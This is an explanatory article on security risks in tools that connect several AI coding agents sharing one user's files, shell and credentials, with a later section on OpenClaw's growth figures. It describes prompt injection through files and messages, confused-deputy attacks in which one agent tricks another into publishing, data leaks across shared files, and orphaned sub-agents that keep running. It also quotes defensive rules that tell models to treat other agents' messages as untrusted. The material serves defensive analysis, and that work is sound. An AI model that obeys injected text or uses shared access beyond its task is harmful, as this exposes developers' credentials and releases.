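# Security of open-source tools that connect multiple AI agents with shared system access

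## What these tools are and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it take actions, such as editing files or calling a web service. Many developers now run several agents at once, connecting them with open-source programs that pass messages between agents, assign tasks and start new agents. The agents usually run on one computer under one person's login, so they share the same files, command line and online accounts. A fault in one agent, or in the software that connects them, can therefore affect anything the other agents can access.

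### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A model on its own takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls and stops after one answer. It can write a request to run a command, but another program has to run it, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. This program is the harness, which supplies the model's context and carries out its actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses. Some engineers use "harness" only for the part that carries out actions and call the prompts and tool descriptions "scaffolding", but the broad sense, everything around the model, is good enough for questions of security.

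*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI's Michael Bolin (2026), describes the cycle in detail. Suppose a developer asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The harness combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command in this folder". If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. A single request from the developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

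The most important step for security is when tool output is added to the prompt. Once the agent has opened the README, the file's contents are in the same text as the developer's request. Codex labels parts of the prompt with roles that mark how much weight each should carry, but a label cannot prevent the model from acting on a sentence it found in a file. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it to make the model follow their instructions.

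Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, define a tool call to include reading as well as writing. That seems right, because although reading an email changes nothing in the inbox, it brings a stranger's words into the prompt. They point out that an inbox is both something to protect and a source of hostile instructions.

Many tools come from outside the harness, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as an open standard for connecting AI systems with data sources and tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. It may run elsewhere as a service or as a process that the harness starts on the developer's own machine. A harness's built-in protections do not automatically extend to MCP servers. For example, Codex has a sandbox that limits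 which files and network addresses a process can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

### Connecting tools, and three agents on a laptop

A harness can often start sub-agents without extra software. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's glossary, a sub-agent works on a delegated task in its own context and returns a summary to the session that started it. A connecting tool lets two or more agents, often made by different companies, exchange messages, tasks or state.

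Some of these tools are tiny. *agmsg* links separate sessions of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and other harnesses through one local SQLite database file, without a message broker (a program that receives and delivers messages). *hcom* also keeps its messages in a local database, but it lets agents read each other's transcripts and terminal screens, watch for file edits, and start or kill one another. Larger tools have a control server that accepts requests to start agents, run tools or change settings.

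*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, draws the boundary in a similar place. It counts a system as multi-agent when at least two separately addressable participants can affect one another's outputs, whether through messages, shared state, group decisions or delegated actions. Three agents that all run on the same model still count as three.

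A single example will serve for most of what follows. A developer has a laptop with three agents on it. One writes code, one tests it, and one publishes releases to a public registry, from which other people install the software. A connecting tool carries messages among them. The developer started all three from the same login, so the operating system treats anything they do as the developer's own doing. They share:

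- files: the project, and also everything else in the developer's home folder;
- the shell, or command line, and through it every program installed on the machine;
- the network, including services that listen only on the laptop itself;
- accounts, such as the code-hosting and cloud services that the developer has signed in to;
- memory, meaning the notes and message histories that agents save and read back later.

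This is shared system access, and it is a large part of why people like the arrangement. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* advertises help with anything the user can do from the command line. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding harness from the defender's side, as a process that can open shells, rewrite folders and make network connections under the operator's identity.

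A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a service. Suppose the publishing agent's credential for the registry is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. If the token is stored in a file in the home folder, the testing agent can read it too, even though testing doesn't require it.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The setup on this laptop violates the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper that security engineers still cite, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that programs and users should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Under this principle, the coding agent would have the project files but no registry token. The testing agent would be able to run the tests and do little else. The publishing agent would have the token and the finished build, but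 would never open a bug report written by a stranger. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, which is relevant here because agents sometimes misread their instructions.

Their paper gives two related principles that apply to the example. The first is that a system should deny access by default and grant it only for stated reasons. Hegelich and colleagues argue that coding agents routinely do the opposite, because they inherit the user's files, credentials and network on installation. The second is to minimise mechanisms that several users share, because information could pass between users through each one. A tool that connects agents is a shared mechanism by design, so anyone who uses one cannot follow this principle fully. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings about where to look closely, not as absolute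 rules.

Least privilege has a well-known gap called the confused deputy problem, named after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes a timesharing company that let its compiler, a program that translates source code, write to a system folder so that it could store usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

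Every check in the story worked as designed. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler holding two authorities, one from the company and one from the user, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and to need authority over things other than files. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the user could not have directed the compiler to write to the billing file, because that would have required giving it a capability the user did not have.

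A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate access and is tricked into using that access for someone else's purpose. Papers on AI agents apply the term to slightly different cases. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee with no right to see the personnel database who asks an agent with access to list everyone's salary. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to injected text that steers an agent towards an attacker's goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission asking another agent that has it, which mistakes the request for an authorized instruction. It adds that language models are especially prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind a prompt.

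Checking identity does not help much in any of these cases. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether the request is allowed. Even if the publishing agent can verify that a message came from the testing agent, that does not establish whether the developer wanted a release.

An attacker who has taken over the testing agent on the laptop as described can read the token directly from a file, so they don't need to use the publishing agent as a deputy. They need to trick that agent only if the developer has moved the token out of the other agents' reach. Separating permissions is still well worth doing, but the attacker can then send the publishing agent a deceptive message instead, so a defence needs to cover both the file and the messages.

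### Four kinds of attacker

The attacker who needs the least access is one who writes content that an agent reads, such as a bug report, a web page or a comment in somebody's source code. This attacker needs no account on the laptop or connection to it, and only has to wait for an agent to open the content.

If a control server listens on an address that outsiders can reach and doesn't check who sent each request, a stranger on the network can send it commands directly, without having to trick a model.

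When a team moves the three agents from one person's laptop to a shared machine, other users of the same server become a risk. OpenClaw is an open-source agent whose control server is called Gateway. Its *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares that agent's authority over its tools, and it rules out sharing one gateway among people who do not trust each other. OpenClaw has named roles for teammates, but its *Trust model* describes them as guardrails for collaboration that do not isolate one user from another. It also warns that a session's identifier only routes messages and does not prove permission.

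The publisher of an add-on gets access when a developer chooses to install it, and any code in the add-on then typically runs with the developer's own rights. Add-ons include MCP servers, software packages and skills, which are installable folders of instructions, sometimes with code, that tell an agent how to do a task. Even an MCP tool that no agent ever calls can have some influence, because the harness may put its description into the prompt. Hegelich and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into MCP, add that a server that was harmless when installed can later become malicious.

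Yang and colleagues classify attackers by where they start: outside the system, at an authorised user's interface, inside a participating agent, or in control of shared parts such as the message router. Content authors start outside. A stranger who gets into the control server gains direct control of the shared parts. Yang treats a compromised agent as a starting position, but on the laptop it is better to treat it as the result of an attack by one of the four attackers. Its reach is then the set of actions an attacker can take after compromising that one agent.

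### Why three agents differ from one

A single agent that wrote, tested and published the software would face much of the same risk, because it would read the same bug reports, including any hostile text in them, and hold the same token. Splitting the work among several agents gives attackers more places to enter: up to three harnesses, each with its own settings and add-ons; the connecting tool's database or server; and the messages between agents, which every agent takes in as input.

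The larger effect is on what an attacker can reach. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a given month. If the three agents were fully isolated from each other, an attacker could get the registry token only through the publishing agent, so the risk to the token would be 5%. On the shared laptop, compromising any of the three is enough, so the risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The risks are probably not independent, though, because the same text will tend to compromise agents built on the same model. That brings the combined risk closer to 5%, but it also means that an attack that compromises one agent is likely to compromise the others.

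Connecting agents can also give the group a dangerous combination of abilities that no single agent has. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning from the programmer Simon Willison about one such combination, which he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Even if no agent has all three, the group can leak a secret if one agent can copy it into a shared file and another can upload that file. Hegelich and colleagues make this point about shared workspaces, where two agents' steps can each look harmless but together cause a leak. Yang and colleagues describe a similar route for instructions, in which outside content passes through honest agents until it reaches one with privileged tools.

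Cleaning up is also harder. Shutting down the agent that first read the hostile text does not remove what it wrote into shared memory. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "orphaned instances", sub-agents that keep running after someone stops their supervisor.

Researchers disagree about how new these problems are. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that multi-agent systems have different kinds of vulnerabilities from single models, and they list 193 threats. A generative AI model proposed about 1,700 candidates for the list, which an expert then reviewed, so the list is better evidence of what people should consider than of what happens in practice. Hegelich and colleagues see many serious harness failures as familiar operating-system and software faults that agents speed up.

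To decide whether the connection between agents caused a particular failure, Yang and colleagues propose removing the connection and checking whether the failure still occurs. If the testing agent leaks a token that it could read anyway, the shared login caused the leak, and the messages between agents played no part. If it persuades the publishing agent to make an unwanted release, the connection mattered. They also caution that interaction does not always make a system less secure. Three agents with narrow, separate permissions could well be safer than one agent with all of those permissions, but they lose that advantage if a developer runs them under one login.

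## How the tools connect agents

Much of a connecting tool's security depends on which process connects the agents, whose account it runs under, where it keeps its state, and who can send it requests. These vary a lot, even among tools that advertise nearly the same features. Some developers run a small message broker on their own computer. Others use a personal assistant that starts sub-agents, write their own program with an agent library, or install a server that manages several coding agents.

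### A message broker on one computer

Agent Exchange, or AX, lets separate sessions of Claude Code, Codex CLI, Grok Build, OpenCode and Pi send each other messages. According to AX's home page, *Put your agents on speaking terms*, the broker and mailbox run on the developer's machine, with no cloud relay. The developer opens a terminal for each agent and starts its harness through AX, giving the agent a name. On the laptop with three agents, `ax codex -n tester` would start Codex as the testing agent, and the other two could then write to "tester" from any folder.

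The names work only within one operating-system user account, and AX's setup instructions point to a program inside that user's home folder, so the broker appears to run under the developer's own login, as the agents do. The broker stores messages and tracks their delivery. The harnesses handle everything else, so each agent keeps its own conversation and permission settings. Only the message routing is "local". According to AX, the agents still send content to their AI providers, including any messages they read.

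Some tools do not use a broker. With agmsg, any program that can write to the shared SQLite file can add a message under any name, because SQLite has no user accounts. Palabre's *Let your AI tools work together* describes a command-line program that passes a task from one harness to another and returns the reply, also without a server. hcom keeps its data in a folder that the user owns and works offline unless the developer sets up a relay to other devices.

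The crudest method imitates a person typing. In *Working with multiple coding agents*, sarthakag describes a small tool, also called ax, that uses the terminal manager tmux to type a message into another agent's window and press Return. This works with almost any harness, but the receiving harness has no obvious way to tell the message from one the developer typed.

### How one message becomes an action

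Suppose the developer has told the testing agent to hand over to the publishing agent once the tests pass. With AX, the handover takes five steps:

1. The testing agent's model writes a call to the tool `ax.send_message`. The call names "publisher" as the recipient and contains the text "Version 2.4 passes all tests, please publish it." The testing agent's harness runs the call.
2. The broker looks up the name and stores the message in the mailbox.
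3. The publishing agent's harness adds the text to its model's context. In the demonstration on AX's home page, Claude Code displays such text below a line that names the sender.
4. The model reads the message along with everything else in its context and proposes an action, such as running the command that uploads a release.
5. The harness compares the proposed action with its own rules, and then runs the command, asks the developer or refuses.

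AX uses a separate adapter for each harness to move messages from the mailbox into the model's context. hyperhive's *Turn loop + MCP* describes how a comparable tool delivers messages. Each hyperhive harness requests messages from the broker, which returns a waiting message immediately or holds the request open for up to 30 seconds in case one arrives. The harness takes one message at a time and starts the model with it.

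From then on, the message is text in a prompt, like the README in the earlier example. In AX's demonstration, the message "Ready for a review" is enough to make Claude Code inspect a signup form. Claude Code replies that an error case is missing, and Codex changes the code. No person relays or approves either message.

A tool could check the sender's identity when the broker accepts a message. AX documents that names work only within a single operating-system user. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* gives much more detail about Claude Code's built-in messaging, which does a similar job for Claude Code sessions without AX. Each session listens on its own socket, a local endpoint that other programs can connect to. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code restricts the socket to the developer's operating-system user. It also gives each session a token, but on those systems it accepts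 connections without one. The restriction keeps out other people on a shared machine, but it doesn't establish which of the developer's own programs sent a message, and all three agents on the laptop run as the same user.

Permission can come into play at two points: when a message arrives, and when the receiving model proposes an action. AX relies on the receiving harness, whose sandbox and approval settings still decide what can run. Claude Code has controls at both points. It can deliver a message, hold it for the developer's approval or drop it. If the developer has chosen no setting, the outcome depends on whether each session asks permission before acting or skips those prompts:

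- A receiving session that asks permission gets every message, except those from senders that identify themselves as skipping prompts.
- A receiving session that skips prompts holds every message for approval, unless the sender identifies itself as skipping them too.

The default is sensible for honest sessions, but it relies on how the sender describes itself. The later safeguards are stronger. Claude Code never treats a message from another session as the developer's consent, and it still asks before any action that the receiving session has no permission for. It also treats a command such as `/compact` in a message as plain text.

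The harness program enforces those rules. Anthropic describes some other rules as instructions to the model: Claude should never change its configuration because another session asked, and should never ask another session to do something that its own session blocked. A model usually follows such instructions, but the program does not guarantee that it will.

Even a perfectly enforced permission check doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because the publishing agent is allowed to publish even if the developer didn't want this release.

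The tools check the content of messages least. Neither AX's home page nor Anthropic's guide describes any screening for hostile instructions. Claude Code does refuse messages longer than about a million characters, drop identical repeats that arrive close together, and queue at most 50 messages for the model to read, which stops two agents from replying to each other forever. Since version 2.1.251, it no longer attaches files that a message mentions with an @ sign, which earlier versions did when the message started a new turn. The model reads the whole message, but the developer sees only a one-line preview unless they expand it.

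One way to guard against harmful message content is to warn the model. *Stop copy-pasting between your AI agents*, a kody.exchange page for a hosted chat service, includes a prompt with instructions to treat messages from other agents as untrusted data and refuse requests for secrets. This may well help, but it again depends on the model following instructions.

A broker at least gives developers one place to add checks, which a design like agmsg's lacks because every agent writes to the file directly. In Scout, another local tool, the broker is meant to be the only program that writes the shared records.

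### An assistant that starts sub-agents

OpenClaw puts more of the work in one process, the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes it as a single long-lived program that holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other chat services. A developer starts it from the command line or has the operating system keep it running. It runs under the account of the person who installed it unless somebody creates a separate one.

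Requests reach the Gateway by three routes. People write to the assistant in a chat app. Control programs, such as the Mac app, the command line and the web interface, connect over WebSocket, which keeps a two-way connection open. Phones and other computers also connect over WebSocket, as "nodes" that offer functions such as the camera, screen recording or location.

By default, the Gateway listens at 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. According to OpenClaw's *Network*, it listens elsewhere only with valid authentication, which can be a shared token or password, or a trusted proxy (another server that checks users first). Each connecting program also presents a device identity and signs a fresh random value, so an attacker can't get in by replaying a recorded connection. A new device must be approved, and the Gateway then issues it its own token.

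The Gateway can automatically approve a device that connects from the same computer. This saves the developer some clicks, but it makes pairing weakest against programs already on that computer. Local connections still require the shared token or password, although one setting turns off this requirement for private networks.

The assistant's model starts a sub-agent by calling the `sessions_spawn` tool. OpenClaw runs the sub-agent in the background and then posts its result to the chat the request came from. Whether an agent has this tool depends on its profile, a preset list of tools. The "coding" profile includes it, while "messaging" and "minimal" do not. By default, the sub-agent uses the caller's model and has no time limit. Its sandbox setting defaults to "inherit", so whether it runs in a sandbox depends on how the parent runs. Under the alternative, "require", OpenClaw rejects the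 request unless the sub-agent will run in a sandbox.

The assistant can also write to an existing session. OpenClaw inserts the message into that session, waits for a reply and may allow a limited number of further turns between the two. According to OpenClaw, this path is for peers. A sub-agent already has its own channel for returning results. When the user needs a reply, the parent rewrites those results in its own voice, so the user may never see the sub-agent's original words.

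OpenClaw can also run other companies' harnesses, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. According to OpenClaw's *ACP agents*, it does so through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), and the software behind the protocol controls each session and its cancellation. OpenClaw's setup table shows that several of these harnesses depend on logins or keys already on the host computer. AX only carries messages, and the developer starts each harness, whereas a chat message can lead OpenClaw to start a Claude Code session on the developer's machine.

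### A library the developer programs

AG2, LangGraph and CrewAI are libraries for building agents. A developer includes the library in their own program, so it needs no separate broker or server. In AG2, the program calls `agent.ask(...)` to start a turn with an agent and `reply.ask(...)` to continue it. AG2 supplies the loop that calls the model and runs its tools.

The developer can fix the order of work in ordinary code. A release program might ask the coding agent for a change, run the tests itself, and call the publishing agent only if the tests succeed. Hostile text in a bug report then cannot get a change published without passing the tests, provided that the coding agent has no other way to publish. The text can still affect the code that the agent writes, and it can spread whenever the program copies one agent's answer into another's prompt. Much of the benefit disappears if the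 developer lets a model choose which agent runs next.

The process here is the developer's own program, and it runs under whichever account starts it. Its state stays in memory unless the developer saves it. Agents inside one process also share its memory and its environment variables, where programs often keep keys. They therefore share more than the three harnesses on the laptop, which run as separate processes.

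Who can send requests depends on what the developer builds around the library. A script that runs from a terminal accepts requests only from the person at the terminal. If the developer makes the same script reachable at a web address, it becomes a control server, and the developer has to add the checks it needs.

### Local and networked MCP servers

Many connecting tools attach to the harness as MCP servers, which offer functions such as "send message" for the model to call. *Introducing AIMX*, by uzyn, describes MCP's two standard ways to attach a server. With stdio, the harness starts the server as a local program and exchanges text with it through standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs separately and the harness sends requests to a web address. The developer of AIMX, an email server for agents, chose stdio because the server and the agents run on the same machine.

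postbag, which passes messages between Claude Code and Codex, shows the local method. The developer registers the command `postbag-mcp` with each harness, and each harness then starts its own copy. The copy runs under the developer's account with the developer's rights. It opens no network port, and strangers have nothing to connect to. Two copies that need to exchange messages must have somewhere to meet, usually a file or local database, and any program that can write there can interfere.

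One networked server can handle all the agents. According to SynapBus's *Documentation*, the developer starts a single message server on port 8900 and gives every harness the address `http://localhost:8900/mcp`. On an ordinary computer, any local program can connect to a localhost port, including programs that belong to other users. The operating system limits Claude Code's sockets to one user, but a networked MCP server has to check its callers itself.

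That check matters even more for a server elsewhere on the internet. ax-cli, which is not part of Agent Exchange, connects harnesses to a hosted MCP server and has the user sign in through a browser with OAuth 2.1, a standard way to grant an application access to an account. Scripts have no browser, so they exchange a longer-lived access token for a short-lived one. The harness presents tools from remote and local servers to the model in the same way, so a developer who sees only a list of tools may not notice which kind of server each tool comes from.

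### Servers that manage several agents

Ruflo, formerly Claude Flow, coordinates groups of up to 100 agents and gives them a shared long-term memory. Its central component is an MCP bridge, a networked MCP server with 233 tools. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* reports that these tools cover shell commands, databases, memory and agent management. Noma Labs, the security firm that studied the bridge, describes it as the one point through which every agent action passes.

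In Ruflo's standard Docker setup, the bridge runs in a container with its own file system, under a user named "node" rather than the developer's login. Someone who takes over the bridge does not automatically get access to the home folder on the developer's laptop, but can read the keys for the model providers as "node". Ruflo keeps its state in a MongoDB database and in AgentDB, a store of patterns that shapes the agents' later output.

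The bridge accepts requests on port 3001. Before version 3.16.3, the default setup made that port available on every network the computer was connected to and required no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could use all 233 tools. SecurityWeek reports that version 3.16.3 fixes this.

Omnigent splits the work between a server and one or more runners. ZenML's *Meta-Harness Architecture for Multi-Agent Orchestration at Scale* explains that the server stores sessions, policies, skills and the list of MCP servers, while the runners execute the agents' work on a laptop, a development machine or a cluster. To run agents on a laptop in the version for Microsoft's cloud, the developer signs in with `omni login` and registers the machine with `omni host`, according to Microsoft.

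Omnigent's server intercepts each tool call an agent proposes and applies the team's policies, a check that AX leaves entirely to each harness. A policy can depend on earlier events in the session, such as which documents the agent has read, how much risk it has built up or how much it has spent. In one example from Databricks, an agent can by default change only the Google Drive documents that it created in the same session. A model cannot override such a rule, but the rule covers only actions that pass through Omnigent as tool calls.

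The server also lets more people give agents instructions. OpenAlternative's *Omnigent* lists a terminal, a web page, desktop and phone apps, and a programming interface. A developer can share a live session by link, and teammates can then read its history and steer the agent. Their instructions take effect on the runner's machine, within the limits of the runner's sandbox and account. The version that Databricks operates connects to the customer's sign-in system, so the customer's user accounts determine who gets in. A team that runs its own server has to set up sign-in itself. The server needs particular care because it may send work to several people's laptops.

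### Message services outside the machine

A hosted service lets agents on different computers message each other, so the messages leave the laptop. TalkTo works much like a team chat. According to TalkTo's *Messaging for agents*, the developer creates a "server", connects each harness through a plugin or as an MCP server, and signs in through a browser. The creator of a server adds people one at a time. Every agent on the server can read every channel and every direct chat, so direct chats are not private. Message retention ranges from 90 days to unlimited, depending on the price. The software is open source, and teams can also host it themselves.

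Jotbus encrypts messages and files before they leave the machine. According to Jotbus' *Give your coding agents a shared scratchpad*, the company stores only ciphertext and never receives the key. This protects the contents from the company and from anyone who breaks into its servers, but it also prevents Jotbus from screening messages and files. Guests can join with an invitation and no account, so the invitation works much like a bearer token. kody.exchange warns that its link for human observers also works as an invitation until the room is full, because it displays the instructions for joining.

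The services and local tools also differ in whether a message can start work while nobody is watching. Jotbus delivers a message when the receiving agent is next active and never wakes an idle one. Claude Code starts a new turn when a message reaches an idle session. On the developer's laptop, a message could therefore set a publishing agent to work in the middle of the night, with only its harness's rules to stop it.

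The table compares the designs, with the standard setup where a tool offers several.

| Tool | Connecting process | Account | State | Who can send requests | Documented checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX (local broker) | Broker on the developer's machine | Apparently the developer's login | Local mailbox | Agents of the same operating-system user | Receiving harness's sandbox and approvals |
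| OpenClaw (assistant with sub-agents) | One long-running Gateway | Whoever starts the Gateway | The Gateway's computer | Chat users, control programs and paired devices | Token or password, device approval, tool profiles |
| AG2 (library) | The developer's own program | Whoever runs the program | Program memory, plus anything the developer saves | Anyone who can call the program | Those the developer writes |
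| Ruflo (managing server) | MCP bridge in a container | The container's "node" user | MongoDB and AgentDB | Before 3.16.3, anyone who could reach port 3001 | Before 3.16.3, no authentication on the bridge |
| Omnigent (managing server) | Central server, with runners on other machines | The server operator's account; each runner's own account | Central server | Users of its apps and programming interface, and teammates in shared sessions | Policies on tool calls, runner sandbox |
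| TalkTo (hosted messages) | Hosted message server | The service operator's | Hosted server, for 90 days or longer | Agents of people the creator adds | Browser sign-in, membership |
| Jotbus (hosted messages) | Hosted relay, with a client on each machine | The service operator's; the developer's for the client | Ciphertext on the service, keys on members' machines | Anyone with an invitation | Invitation, encryption |

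## Why developers adopted them so quickly

OpenClaw's growth is the best documented of any connecting tool. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in late November 2025 as Warelay, then renamed it CLAWDIS and later Clawdbot. On 27 January 2026, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, he renamed it Moltbot. Three days later he settled on OpenClaw because Moltbot had never sounded right to him. According to catalaize's *OpenClaw*, scammers seized the old account names during the roughly ten seconds it took to switch names, and launched a cryptocurrency token that reached a market value of $16 million. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take over the project.

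For two months, hardly anyone noticed OpenClaw. Users of GitHub, the site that hosts its code, can mark a project with a star, and BestHub's *When OpenClaw Overtook React*, a reposted article and not a strong source, reports that OpenClaw had only 1,000 stars on 24 January. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reports that it then gained 25,000 stars in a single day, and UNU's *The lobster in the machine* reports a gain of 60,000 in 72 hours. Later counts come from Willison (2026), the project's own page, the charting site Star History, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). The last column of the table divides each gain by the number of days it took.

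| Date (2026) | Stars | Forks | New stars per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | 1,000 | – | – | BestHub |
| 15 February | 196,000 | – | about 8,900 | Willison |
| 2 March | 247,000 | 47,700 | about 3,400 | Project page |
| 19 May | 372,800 | 77,300 | about 1,600 | Star History |
| 26 August | about 388,000 | 81,000 | about 150 | GitHub |

The total kept rising long after the excitement had faded. At the end of August, Franzen (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that enthusiasm had cooled substantially since its peak in March. Plushcap's *OpenClaw*, which tracks how often companies mention the project in their posts, shows that mentions fell from 575 in the busiest week to 33 in the week of 5 October.

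Other tools have grown quickly too. SecurityWeek reported that Ruflo had more than 67,000 GitHub stars by summer 2026. Noma Labs reported about 10 million downloads and 1 million active users for Ruflo, but it also found the serious flaw in Ruflo's bridge, and a larger user base makes that discovery look more important. Hermes Agent, a personal agent from Nous Research, went from about 6,000 stars to 243,000 in six months, according to ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post.

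### What stars, forks and downloads count

Starring a project on GitHub takes one click and doesn't require installing anything. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) explains that some people use stars as bookmarks and others to show approval to their followers. GitHub doesn't readily show how many people visit a project, so stars get more attention than they deserve. People also seldom remove their stars, so the total is a poor measure of current use.

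Some stars may not come from interested people. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of open-source multi-agent frameworks, cites earlier research that found six million suspected fake stars on GitHub between 2019 and 2024. It also flagged 40,547 of Langflow's 146,655 stars (27.7%), using signs such as new accounts, empty profiles and sudden bursts. The study calls these stars anomalous rather than fake because a project that goes viral also attracts bursts of new accounts.

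A fork is a copy of the project under another user's account. Developers usually make one to change the code or to propose a change to the original, so a fork suggests more interest than a star, but many forks are never changed. Steinberger, quoted in The AI Corner, counted more than 18,000 people who opened an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change) in eight months. That is fewer than one person for every twenty stars. Even this count is an imperfect measure of interest, because OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that some contributors ran automated systems that opened hundreds of pull requests each.

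Download counts can overstate or understate use. Amplifying's *npm downloads* points out that npm, the registry that distributes many of these programs, counts package installs, not people. For one week in spring 2026, daily installs of Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then fell straight back, apparently because automated build systems were fetching the package repeatedly. Claude Code's npm downloads fell sharply in late April because Anthropic had started recommending other installers, which npm doesn't count.

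Frequent releases also inflate OpenClaw's download count. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, says the project shipped 106 releases in 230 days. A computer that fetched every one would have downloaded OpenClaw about three times a week. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) counts 4.7 million downloads in a week as 4.7 million people, which could be a large overestimate.

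OpenClaw's developers don't know how many people use it, because it leaves feature statistics off by default and gives installations no identifier. They have designed an optional counter, but they say it measures installations, "not people or engagement". *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, gives more than 3 million monthly users and more than 500,000 running copies as of April 2026. Those figures imply about six users per copy, which is possible if families and teams share a personal assistant, but it is more likely that at least one of the estimates is off.

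### How many developers run several agents

OpenClaw's popularity is also only weak evidence that developers want to connect agents to one another. The tool can start sub-agents, but many people install it to have one assistant that answers on WhatsApp.

Surveys strongly indicate that single agents are now common. JetBrains (2026) found that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work in January 2026. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of agents at work rose from 14% of respondents in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. The 14% and 37% figures come from different surveys, one annual and the other a shorter "pulse" survey, so part of the rise may reflect who answered.

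There is less evidence on the use of several agents at once, and it suggests that adoption is limited. Burk (2026), in *State of Agentic Coders (Q1 2026)*, collected 199 valid responses and concluded that most developers do not run multi-agent workflows. The largest group, 31%, wrote prompts, reviewed the generated code and made targeted fixes. The sample is small, but people who answer a survey about agentic coding are probably keener on it than most, which makes the result more convincing. Temporal, which sells software for running such workflows, found in *How engineers use AI agents today* that fewer than 10% of engineers in each of the two groups it compared used LangGraph or the related LangChain.

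Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* gives a higher figure, with 57% of organisations using agents for multi-stage workflows. But one agent can carry out many stages, so this doesn't show that those organisations connect agents. People who run several agents at once seem to be a fast-growing minority of a very large group.

### What probably drove the growth

No study has directly compared the possible causes. The closest is *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition--Affect--Conation Framework* (2026), a user survey. People who found OpenClaw personalised, intelligent and better than the alternatives tended to view it more favourably, and those who viewed it favourably were more likely to intend to use it. These measured associations concern only opinions and intentions, and would probably hold for most software that people like. For the other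 possible causes, the best evidence is usually the order of events.

Better models are a likely reason developers adopted these tools so quickly. O'Reilly compares OpenClaw with AutoGPT, an autonomous agent that gained GitHub stars just as fast in April 2023. AutoGPT got stuck in loops and ran up large bills, and people soon stopped using it. OpenClaw mostly combined old ideas, such as scheduled jobs, plug-ins and connections to chat apps, but by 2026 models could use several tools in sequence and recover from errors. Both tools were free and open source, so a free licence cannot explain why OpenClaw lasted longer.

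Easy installation is a weaker explanation than it first appears. BestHub lists the one-line install command among the causes, and a single command certainly makes a tool easier to try. But when Rudolph introduced version 2.0 in August, after OpenClaw had gained almost all of its stars, he named installation as the first thing the project needed to make easier. Panto, a software vendor, reports that people in China queued in March for free help installing it, which suggests that many of them couldn't do it alone, even with a one-line command.

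Connecting tools also let people use subscriptions they already have. AX links harnesses that the developer has installed and signed in to, and OpenClaw 2.0 starts its setup by checking for an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, API keys or local models. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports from a 2026 survey that Claude is the model developers most often buy with their own money.

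The anonymous *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief* states that on 4 April Anthropic stopped third-party tools from using Claude subscriptions, so their users had to pay for each call. *After the Party* (2026), which measured activity in OpenClaw's code, found that monthly commits (saved changes) rose from 2,151 in December to a peak of 16,832 in May, then fell to 7,124 in June. The peak after the cut-off suggests that cheap access was not essential to the project's development, but commits only measure developers' activity, and ordinary users may have reacted differently. It is also unclear how complete the cut-off was, since Claude subscriptions were back on OpenClaw's list by August.

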